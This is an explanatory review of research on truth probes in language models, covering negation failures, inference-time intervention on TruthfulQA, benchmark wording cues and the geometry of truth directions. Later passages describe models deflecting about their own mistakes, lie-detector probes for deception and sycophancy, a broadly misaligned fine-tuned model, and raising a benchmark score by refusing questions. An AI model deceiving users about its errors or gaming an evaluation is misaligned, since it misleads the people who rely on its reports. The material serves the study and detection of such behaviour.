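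Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent open and closed models still gave the same answer after negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their test measures only answers, though, and a model might represent a negated statement correctly and still answer such a question badly. The reversed scores on negated facts suggest that LLaMA-30b did register something about these sentences, so insensitivity to negation doesn't fully explain the failure.

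### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements from several models, including LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, and found the same failure on negated ones. They traced it to two directions in activation space. The first, a general truth direction called t_G, separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they contain "not". The second, t_P, also separates them, but in opposite orders for affirmative and negated statements. There were already signs of this arrangement in Marks and Tegmark's 2023 plots of negated sentences.

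In symbols, the activation a of a statement is approximately

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τ·p is +1 for true affirmative and false negated statements, and −1 for the other two kinds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences gives a weight of 1 to the reading along t_G and 1.5 to the reading along t_P, and labels a sentence true if the weighted sum is positive.

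| Sentence | Correct label | Reading along t_G | Reading along t_P | Total | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | +1 | +1 | +2.5 | True |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | True |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly by a wide margin and both negated ones incorrectly by a narrow margin. Its training could not have prevented this, because the two readings always agree on affirmative sentences. The weight on each reading depends on how strongly that reading separates the training sentences. With a weight of 0.6 on t_P instead of 1.5, the probe would have classified all four sentences correctly, so the same account also covers models in which a probe trained on affirmative sentences works on negated ones.

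This explanation also fits the partial reversal. Real activations vary around these idealised values. If the totals follow a bell curve wide enough to lower accuracy on affirmative sentences to 82%, accuracy on negated sentences comes out at about 43%, because many totals near −0.5 or +0.5 cross the threshold by chance. Levinstein and Herrmann measured 37% to 41% on negated facts. The example's weights are invented, so the rough match proves little, but the example shows that a score somewhat below 50% needs no special explanation.

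### Training on both kinds of sentence

Adding negated examples to the training data removes the error because the two readings are then no longer correlated. When a mass-mean probe is trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the true ones have readings of (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), which average to (+1, 0). The false ones have readings of (−1, −1) and (−1, +1), which average to (−1, 0). The difference between these averages is (2, 0), so the probe gives t_P no weight and classifies all four kinds of sentence correctly.

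Adding a few negated examples to the training set is not enough to fix the probe. If a share f of the training sentences is negated, with true and false ones in equal numbers, the weight on t_P shrinks from 1.5 to 1.5 × (1 − 2f). With 3% negated sentences, roughly the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on facts, the weight falls only to 1.41, and the probe still gets negated sentences wrong. In this example the errors stop only when more than one training sentence in six is negated. SAPLMA is not a linear probe, so it need not follow this arithmetic exactly, and its scores did rise above 50% after the extra training. But the calculation makes it less surprising that 550 sentences did not fix the classifier.

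The two directions also help explain why CCS failed. Between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the value along t_G changes sign and the value along t_P stays the same. A probe that used t_G would therefore have a low loss, while one that used t_P would give both sentences the same probability and have a high loss. If LLaMA-30b had a usable t_G at these layers, CCS could have reached a low loss by detecting truth, but detecting "not" or some other feature gave an equally low loss.

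Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), that learns t_G from labelled statements of both polarities. Its reported accuracy differs between versions of the work. The listing for the December 2024 NeurIPS conference gives 95% on simple statements and 82% on more complex "real-world" lies, 12 and 11 points better than an earlier approach. The published abstract gives 94% for both, and the slides from their talk give 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points, for the real-world lies.

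The real-world figure rests on only 52 scenarios, which Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote for an earlier study, so one more mistake would lower it by about two percentage points. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 responses by three models that were playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. They call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts. Mixing affirmative and negated sentences does this for polarity.

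### An independent check

A small model from another family shows the same pattern. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B. He calculated one mass-mean direction, t_A, from the affirmative sentences and another, t_N, from the negated ones. Their sum points along t_G, and their difference points along t_P.

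On held-out facts, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative sentences but 0.079 for negated ones, meaning it ranked a false negated sentence above a true one about 92% of the time. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the negated sentences. The affirmative direction's reversal was far stronger than the one in LLaMA-30b. It occurred at layer 14, in the middle of the model, so reading a late layer cannot have caused it.

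The angle between the two truth directions explains the strength of the reversal. The cosine of an angle is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, compared with about −0.38 in the example with weights of 1 and 1.5. When the cosine is negative, the flipping component is larger than the general one, and a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative sentences will, on average, score false negated sentences above true ones.

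Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which true and false sentences differed most in a mix of affirmative and negated sentences, without using polarity labels. This direction was nearly the same as t_P (cosine 0.959) and not very similar to t_G (0.157). Methods that assume the most prominent difference between true and false sentences is truth itself could therefore fail badly on mixed data.

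### Which models treat negation consistently?

Whether the reversal appears depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about animal classes, cities, element symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish vocabulary, then tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression (the standard linear probe), a support vector machine (which places the boundary as far as possible from both groups), mass-mean and a neural network like SAPLMA.

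| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Mistral-7B also passed on four topics, though only barely on scientific facts. It is the same size as Llama-2-7B, which passed on none, so parameter count alone does not explain the difference. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks. But the models also differ in training data and training methods, and eight Llama models and one Mistral model are too few to separate these causes.

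Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass by ranking negated statements only slightly better than chance. They also chose the layer to probe in each model using labelled statements that included negated ones, which gives the probes a small advantage they would not get from a purely affirmative training set.

Bao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Levinstein and Herrmann. They argue that the inconsistency lies in the model and that simple probes can find a truth direction if the model has one. As evidence, they report that the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards. They did not test LLaMA-30b, so their results do not show whether its truth direction was inconsistent or whether the late layers hid a consistent one.

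They also checked that the probes were not creating the signal. On the animal statements, all four probes had an AUROC of 1.0 when applied to Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also worked on compound sentences. On Llama-3.1-8B, they scored above chance on every topic for sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or", although they did worse with "or" on three of the six topics. They were also of some use on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, about 55% of which were correct. The support vector machine accepted 80% of these answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct, which implies that only about a fifth of the rejected answers were.

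Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main comparison. They reasoned that the affirmative and general truth directions move closer together as models improve, so a probe designed to separate them would gain little. In their tests, TTPD's output also resembled the mass-mean probe's. Their reasoning may hold for the 70-billion-parameter models. But on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models for which Bürger and colleagues' finding should matter most, probes trained only on affirmative statements still failed on two of six topics. Anyone probing a model of that size would therefore need negated examples in the training data.

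## Can truth probes on attention heads make a model answer more truthfully?

Probes on attention heads can make a model answer more truthfully, at least on the benchmark that supplied their training data. In June 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI). They trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, then shifted the output of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model wrote its answers. ITI raised the model's score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 30.5% to 43.5%. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Putting example answers in the prompt instead gave LLaMA-7B a higher score than ITI did, 49.5%. Some of ITI's gain may come from a more cautious style, because true and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in wording.

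### One probe per attention head

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and politics, and most of them invite a common misconception. Each question has about 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers on average. When the question is whether water can be turned into wine, a true answer is "No, water cannot be turned into wine" and a false one is "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine". Li and colleagues joined each question to each of its answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled pairs.

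LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The researchers ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token, a list of 128 numbers. For each head they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance. The best probe, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly.

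Chance is higher than 50% here because the false answers outnumber the true ones. *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, IBM's tutorial for its steering software, builds the same kind of dataset from 797 of the questions and gets 2,539 true and 3,252 false examples. A probe that always predicted "false" would score 56% on that dataset.

The 83.3% figure is probably somewhat too high. The best of 1,024 scores is usually partly luck, though with nearly 1,200 validation pairs this should add no more than a few points. The data split may matter more. Li and colleagues describe splitting the question-answer pairs at random, so answers to the same question could end up in both the training and validation sets. If a question has seven answers and one is in the validation set, the chance that none of the other six is in the training set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Nearly every validation answer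 therefore had another answer to the same question in training, and many of these were paraphrases. A probe could learn from one answer that claims about miracles and wine are false, then apply this to another. With only 128 weights it can't store 817 questions this way, so the effect is probably limited, but a split by question would have removed it. Li and colleagues did split by question when they tested the intervention, so the results on written answers don't have this problem.

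### What the wording of the answers gives away

A probe trained on TruthfulQA can also score well by picking up differences in wording. Researchers first noticed weaknesses in the benchmark's multiple-choice version, which offers one correct answer among several wrong ones. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions.

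One trick is to eliminate any answer that implies another, since only one option can be correct. If "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would be too. Another trick is to pick the odd one out, because many wrong answers paraphrase each other. Turner's working version, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 to spot these patterns, scored about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

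*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* presents the benchmark developers' response, a two-choice version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, matched in format and length where possible. The developers also argued that past scores were probably valid. If models had been using the extra options as clues, capable models should have done better with more options, but nearly all of them did better with two. This is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% with two options and much less with five or more.

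The odd-one-out trick does not affect the multiple-choice scores in the ITI paper, because they follow the original procedure, which computes the probability of each answer without showing the model the other options. The wording of individual answers is a bigger problem for the probes, and the two-choice version did not remove it.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the new version to pick the correct answer from each pair without seeing the question. On the other half, it chose correctly 83% of the time. This is close to Li and colleagues' 83.3% only by coincidence, because choosing between two answers is a different task from judging one. Qwen3-4B may also have used its knowledge of the world, since "the Earth is flat" is recognisably false without any question.

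Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out such knowledge by using only six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its tokens
- how varied its vocabulary is

A linear classifier with these six inputs separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy on the 790 pairs of the two-choice version, where chance is 50%. The researchers kept both answers to each question on the same side of the split. Most of the signal came from negation, and removing the negation count alone lowered accuracy to 62.5%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The researchers caution that this difference is partly legitimate, since many questions ask about a misconception and "No" is often the right reply.

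A follow-up test shows that classifiers can learn surface cues from such data. It used 131 questions and answers, written by a language model and checked by hand, in which the cues point the wrong way. The false answer is hedged, longer or opens with "No", and the true one is a bare assertion. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these right. After training on 476 pairs with most of the surface cues removed, it got 45.0%. The test did not include attention-head probes, but those probes were trained on the same kind of answers.

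This connects to SAPLMA's trouble with "not", because negation is correlated with truth in TruthfulQA. A direction that separates TruthfulQA's true and false answers may therefore combine truth with negation and caution, so shifting a model's activations along it could make the model more cautious as well as more accurate. The same doubt applies to Aiersilan's high scores on TruthfulQA.

### Shifting the best heads

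ITI uses the probes' accuracy to decide where to intervene. Li and colleagues rank the heads, keep the best K, and add a fixed vector to the output of each one at every token the model generates:

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ (Attₕ(Pₕ x) + α σₕ θₕ)

This is the attention step introduced earlier, with one new term. θₕ is the truth direction for head h, a vector of length 1. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the new term. For heads outside the top K, θₕ is zero, so the new term has no effect.

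Li and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on K = 48 and α = 15. With these settings, ITI alters 48 of the 1,024 heads, fewer than 5%, and shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations along its direction. If a head's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.2 along that direction, ITI would shift each output by 3.

Suppose the readings for true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between them separates them with 83% accuracy. Their averages would then be only about 1.4 standard deviations apart, measured over all the readings. ITI moves a head about ten times that distance, far beyond the typical true answer. The model can presumably still write sensible text because ITI doesn't shift most heads.

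ITI adds the same vector whatever the question, so it can't supply the model with facts. Any additional correct answer has to come from information the model already had, or from a change in how readily it makes claims.

Li and colleagues compared several choices for θₕ on LLaMA-7B, and tuned the strength separately for each.

| Direction | True × informative |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
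| Random direction | 31.2% |
| Direction found by CCS | 33.4% |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| Mass-mean direction | 42.3% |

The mass-mean direction worked far better than the probe's weights, even though ITI chose the heads by the probe's accuracy. The direction that best classifies answers evidently need not be the one that best changes them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, credit ITI with the earliest sign of this difference and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for awareness of high-stakes situations, trained linear probes detected best and mass-mean directions steered best. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed, which they attribute partly to the data.

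### Scores on TruthfulQA and elsewhere

In the main test, the models wrote free-form answers. A version of GPT-3 that the benchmark's developers had trained for the purpose judged whether each answer was true, and a similar model judged whether it was informative. The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. ITI, fine-tuning and prompting could each use 5% of TruthfulQA, or roughly 300 question-answer pairs.

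| Model and method | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| with ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| with examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| with examples in the prompt and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% |
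| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% |

Vicuna is another LLaMA model, trained on conversations. The paper's abstract describes Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness, but these numbers are the combined score.

On LLaMA-7B, ITI did better than fine-tuning on the same small amount of data but worse than prompting, and adding it to prompting gained only two points. Multiple-choice accuracy barely moved, from 25.7% to 25.9%. ITI therefore changed what LLaMA-7B wrote much more than it changed which reference answer the model gave the highest probability. If ITI had simply made true statements more likely, the multiple-choice score should have risen more. It rose by four to six points in the instruction-tuned models, which is better evidence of a general shift towards truth.

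Li and colleagues found that the intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text unrelated to the benchmark. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, meaning it gave the average next token about 27% less probability. Vicuna's loss rose more, from 2.63 to 3.36, and its absolute gain in truthfulness was second only to Alpaca's.

The researchers also tested the directions found on TruthfulQA on multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which contain trivia-style questions, and MMLU, which contains exam questions. Accuracy rose by between one and five points on all three. These gains are small, but they make it unlikely that ITI only teaches a model the peculiarities of TruthfulQA. The increase on MMLU also suggests that the intervention did not damage the model's knowledge.

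### Answers of "I have no comment"

A model can avoid saying anything false by declining to answer. TruthfulQA's graders count "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and the prompt that Li and colleagues print in an appendix encourages this reply. They found that a stronger push makes answers more truthful but less helpful, and they chose the push's strength, α, to balance the two.

Multiplying the two shares is meant to keep a model from scoring well by refusing to answer, but a model can still raise its score by refusing some questions. Suppose a model gives 100 informative answers, of which 40 are true. Its score is 40% × 100% = 40%. If it replaces 20 of its false answers with "I have no comment", 60% of its answers are true and 80% are informative, so its score rises to 48% even though it answers no more questions correctly.

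The published figures limit how much of ITI's gain could have come from refusals. If a share T of the answers is true and a share I is informative, at least T − (1 − I) must be both. For LLaMA-7B with ITI, T is 49.1% and the product of T and I is 43.5%, so I is about 88.6%. At least 37.7% of the answers were therefore both true and informative. Without ITI, only 31.6% of the answers were true, so at most 31.6% were both. ITI therefore increased the share of true and informative answers by at least 6 points, possibly less than half of the reported 13. For Alpaca, the same calculation gives a gain of at least 31 of the reported 33 points, so refusals explain almost none of it.

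*A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, a small later experiment written for a training programme in AI safety research, shows the trade-off. It used Li and colleagues' code and added "I don't know" answers to the group that defines the true side of the mass-mean direction. It tested several weights for those answers on 790 questions. With a weight of ten, false answers fell by 2.7 percentage points compared with a weight of one. But the model lost a true and informative answer on 72 questions and gained one on 63, a difference well within chance. Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which TruthfulQA's main score does not determine.

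### Does the model know more than it says?

Li and colleagues presented ITI as a way to close a gap between what a model knows and what it says. They measured the model's knowledge by the accuracy of its best probe and its statements by the score for its written answers. Their introduction puts the gap at about 40 percentage points, but their forum post about the work gives 83% for probing and 30% for writing, a gap of 53 points. The idea spread quickly. An article in The Decoder, *Honest LLaMA new method could make ChatGPT more truthful*, reported that language models "know more than they reveal".

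Neither difference measures hidden knowledge, because the two scores have different scales. A probe with no information about which answers are true still gets 56% of the question-answer pairs right by labeling them all false. A model without the relevant information has no such baseline when it has to write an answer.

A rough correction shows how much this matters. Assume that a probe recognises a share k of the answers for certain and, on the rest, does as well as some baseline g. Its accuracy is then

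accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g

With an accuracy of 83.3% and g = 56%, k is about 62%. If g is instead the 68.9% accuracy that surface features reach on the two-choice version, k falls to about 46%. The 68.9% comes from a differently balanced set of answers, and some surface cues overlap with the truth, so the 46% is only an illustration. But both values of k are much closer than 83% to the 31.6% of LLaMA-7B's written answers that were true.

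The score for written answers also depends on the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt, without any access to activations, raised it to 49.5%, which is within the corrected range. So it is possible that a well-prompted LLaMA-7B already wrote most of what its best probe could identify.

Recognising a correct answer is also easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues show this with competition-style mathematics problems that exist in both multiple-choice and written-answer formats. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on the multiple-choice versions, and in 85% of the cases where the two results differed, it got the multiple-choice version right and the written one wrong. Similarly, a person who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may still pick it from a list, which doesn't mean they were concealing it.

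A fair comparison would give the probe and the model the same task. One way is to ask the model whether each answer is true and compare its judgments with the probe's. Azaria and Mitchell did this for OPT-6.7b, and their classifier, SAPLMA, did much better, but OPT was weak at answering questions. Another way is to apply a probe to answers that the model wrote itself. When Servedio and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA questions, SAPLMA scored close to chance, though on a deliberately hard selection.

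The ITI paper's best evidence for unused knowledge is the effect of the intervention. The vector is the same for every question and the test questions were new, so Alpaca's additional correct answers must rely on information in its weights. This supports the weaker claim that a model can answer more questions correctly than it does by default. Prompting with examples supports the same claim, but neither result shows how much knowledge remains unused.

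### How other researchers received ITI

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper by Li and colleagues as a spotlight in 2023. Early comments on the forum post were mostly favourable, and one reader called the method reasonably data-efficient. Readers also raised objections that later work has partly confirmed.

One reader estimated from the printed answers that the automatic judge had misclassified perhaps 10% to 20% of them, and another thought it tended to accept false answers as true. Errors of this size would not erase Alpaca's gain of more than 30 points, but they could affect comparisons with differences of only two or three points. One of them also thought that much of the improvement came from style. In this reading, ITI makes the model imitate someone careful who is reluctant to make claims without good evidence. Such a person would do well on TruthfulQA, and a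 model could imitate them without having any general representation of truth. The surface cues that Namjoo and colleagues found three years later fit this explanation, since habits such as hedging and saying "No" distinguish the benchmark's true answers.

Alpaca's results are hard to explain as only a change in style. If ITI had merely made the model more cautious, its answers should have become less informative, but about 98% of its answers with ITI were informative. A more sceptical tone could still produce informative answers on this benchmark, because "No, that's a myth" is both true and informative when the question is about a myth. The gains on the other three benchmarks are evidence against this explanation, but they are too small to settle the question.

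Independent tests support a real but modest effect. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, tested ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat using 50 open-ended prompts, each with a truthful and a hallucinated continuation written by GPT-4. They measured the probability the model assigned to each continuation with and without ITI, which avoids relying on TruthfulQA's judge or reference answers.

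On the quarter of examples where the model's preference for truth was weakest, ITI raised the log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 on a normalised scale and lowered that of hallucinated ones by 0.08. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a vector to the whole residual stream, raised the first by 0.03 and lowered the second by 0.04. The method was also less effective than its developers had reported for other behaviours. Llama 2 7B Chat already preferred most of the truthful continuations before any intervention, so ITI had less to correct than in LLaMA-7B.

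### Steering for truthfulness in 2025 and 2026

TruthfulQA remained the usual test for truthfulness steering, with ITI's combined score as the main measure. Newer methods have brought moderate improvements. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that its method raised Llama-3-8B's score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of its answers informative. On multiple choice, *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to about 5% and 7% on two versions of the test, but only with 1,024 training examples. With 32 examples, the rival method it tested left two Qwen models less accurate than they were without steering.

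The tests behind such figures can be very small. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) splits 81 questions between finding the direction and measuring the result. Even if all 81 were test questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is as large as many of the improvements being measured.

The need for this kind of steering has also shrunk. When TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, larger models did worse on it because they were better at imitating human misconceptions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now usually score highest, partly because developers train them to be truthful after the initial training on text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024 and since replaced, was probably already close to human performance on the two-choice version.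 A method that helps LLaMA-7B avoid popular myths can therefore do little to improve current models' scores on this benchmark.

Some research has moved from truthfulness to honesty, meaning whether a model's statements match what it represents as true. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, describe two discouraging results from 2025. One study found that simple prompting outperformed steering, and another found that steering had only a weak effect on honesty and that fine-tuning worked better. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of this to poorly chosen training data and layers, and they got stronger results with a more selective form of steering.

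Their training data came from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one under an instruction to be truthful and under an instruction to deflect. A linear probe trained on the activations of the two kinds of answer gives a direction v and a threshold m. ITI pushes every token equally, whereas their method first computes the token's reading ρ along v and leaves the token alone if ρ is above m. Otherwise it moves the reading to a target s that is typical of honest answers:

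h′ = h + (s − ρ) v, if ρ < m

With invented values m = 0 and s = 3, a token with a reading of −2 moves up by 5, to 3, while a token with a reading of 1 doesn't move. A uniform push of 5 would move the second token to 6, well outside the normal range. A variant reflects readings below the threshold to the other side, so −2 becomes 2 and a token just below the threshold hardly changes.

On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, the targeted method raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the reflecting variant raised it to 75.5%. Honesty also improved in Qwen3.6-27B. Herbster and colleagues also applied the direction they had extracted from the original Llama model to a copy that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The targeted method raised the copy's MASK honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, so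 fine-tuning had not moved the direction much.

These results go well beyond ITI's from 2023, but most were judged by another language model, and the steering has side effects. A uniform push lowered Llama's scores on all three general capability tests, even at its best setting. The targeted method preserved Qwen's capability but reduced Llama's somewhat when it steered towards honesty. On Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions often had readings near or below the honesty threshold, so the method pushed tokens that had nothing to do with dishonesty.

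## Do language models represent truth along one direction?

The larger open models of 2023 represented the truth of simple factual statements largely along one direction, while smaller ones did so less consistently. Marks and Tegmark reached this conclusion in work they published in October 2023 and revised in August 2024. They located the activations that carry a model's true-or-false classification of a statement, plotted them, trained probes on them, and altered them to see whether the model's answers changed. Shifting activations along a direction learned from sentences about cities could make a model label false Spanish translations as true. Later experiments on newer models mostly support this finding, but they found several different directions with this effect, so changing a model's answers with one direction doesn't show that it represents truth along only that direction.

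### Statements with one clear answer

Marks blamed part of the dispute about truth probes on messy data. In an interview with Arize AI, he recalled earlier test sentences such as "The earth avoids the sun" and one saying that footballs are spherical. As he remembered it, the second was labeled "false", apparently because someone was thinking of American football. If the labels are ambiguous, or the model doesn't know the facts, a low score is weak evidence about the probe.

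He and Tegmark therefore wrote sets of very simple statements. The cities set has sentences like "The city of Baghdad is in China". It covers only cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and leaves out city-states and cities that share a name. Each city appears in one true and one false sentence. They picked the false country at random, weighted by how often each country appears in the true sentences, because otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would usually have been true.

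Another set pairs Spanish words with English meanings, half of them wrong. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually deleted words with several good translations. A third compares numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, as in "Sixty-three is larger than eighty-one". Excluding multiples of ten leaves 45 numbers, which form 1,980 ordered pairs. The range is narrow because LLaMA-13B represented the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty, which would have dominated the plots.

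Each set has an opposite version, with "not" added to the city and translation sentences and "larger" changed to "smaller". They also joined pairs of city sentences with "both … and" or "either … or". The two halves are true or false independently, so if each were true half the time, only a quarter of the "both" sentences would be true. They therefore made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that both are true half the time. For "either" sentences the probability is 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29, so that both halves are false half the time.

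Researchers can also mislead themselves by writing their own test data, so Marks and Tegmark added three datasets from other people: Azaria and Mitchell's company sentences, a collection of factual associations, and claims written by a version of GPT-3 and labelled by people. These are messier than the datasets they wrote themselves. For example, one of the GPT-3 claims is "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", which is false.

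### Truth and probable wording

True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe could do well by detecting probable text. Marks and Tegmark measured the overlap by correlating each statement's truth with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. A negative correlation means that the true statements tend to be less probable.

| Set | Example | Correlation of truth and probability |
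|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Beijing is not in China | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "jirafa" does not mean "giraffe" | −0.89 |

False negated statements tend to be more predictable than true ones. After "The city of Beijing is not in", "China" makes the sentence false but is more predictable than an arbitrary country that would make it true. A probe that only detected probable text would therefore get most negated statements wrong.

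They also built a set called "likely", which contains no factual claims to judge. LLaMA-13B wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, such as the blurb of a market report on sweaters, and each ended with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. The labels record only which kind of ending a passage has, so a probe trained on them learns to recognise probable wording. Its performance on the factual sets shows how well probability alone separates true statements from false ones.

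### Where a model keeps its verdict

The researchers first used patching to find which activations to examine. They copied activations from one run of a model into another and checked whether the output changed.

Their prompts contained a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one for the model to label. In one prompt, the last statement falsely placed Chicago in Canada. In the other, Toronto replaced Chicago, making the statement true. They ran the model on both prompts and stored every activation. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, replacing the activation of a single token at a single layer with the one from the Toronto run. If this shifted the output towards TRUE, that activation carried information that determines the answer. They repeated this for every token and layer.

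Swapping activations changed the model's answer in three places. The first was over the city's name in early layers, presumably because the activation there identifies the city. The second was at the end of the prompt in late layers, where the model is about to produce its answer. The third was between these, over the end of the statement, including its full stop. A full stop has no connection with Chicago or Toronto, so the model must have moved information about the whole sentence there. These middle activations are the natural candidates for a representation of truth, and the rest of the study concentrates on them.

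LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B both stored information at the closing punctuation, but LLaMA-2-70B did so for cities and not for translations.

Reading activations at the full stop also guards against an artefact. Vicidomini compared sentences with and without one. With a full stop, the last token is the same in the true and false versions, so any difference between their activations comes from the model's computation. Without it, the last token is the answer word, and true and false sentences were slightly distinguishable even before the first layer (average AUROC of 0.534 across six models). Removing the full stop also made truth look more one-dimensional than it was, shrinking the advantage of a full linear probe over a single fixed axis from 0.094 to 0.016.

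### Plots of opposite statements

Marks and Tegmark examined the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The method doesn't use the true/false labels, so if true and false statements separate along the leading directions, whatever distinguishes them is one of the main ways the activations differ.

True and false statements did separate, often sharply. In LLaMA-13B, the early layers showed no separation, but by layer 10 the true and false sentences about cities formed two clear groups. For sentences that joined two claims, the split appeared in later layers.

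Datasets of opposite statements did not always separate true from false along the same direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than". The two directions aligned in LLaMA-2-70B, while the combined plot for LLaMA-2-7B showed no clean separation by truth. The directions also changed across layers. For the cities and negated cities datasets in LLaMA-2-13B, they were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

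Marks considered three explanations. The models might have no truth direction, only features that correlate with truth in each dataset. They might have separate truth directions for different kinds of statement. Or they might have one truth direction plus another feature whose correlation with truth reverses between datasets. He and Tegmark favoured this third explanation and called it "misalignment from correlational inconsistency". The other feature could plausibly be close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a sentence linking them tends to be true if it is affirmative and false if it is negated. Bürger and colleagues later formalised this explanation with two directions, one for truth and one for polarity.

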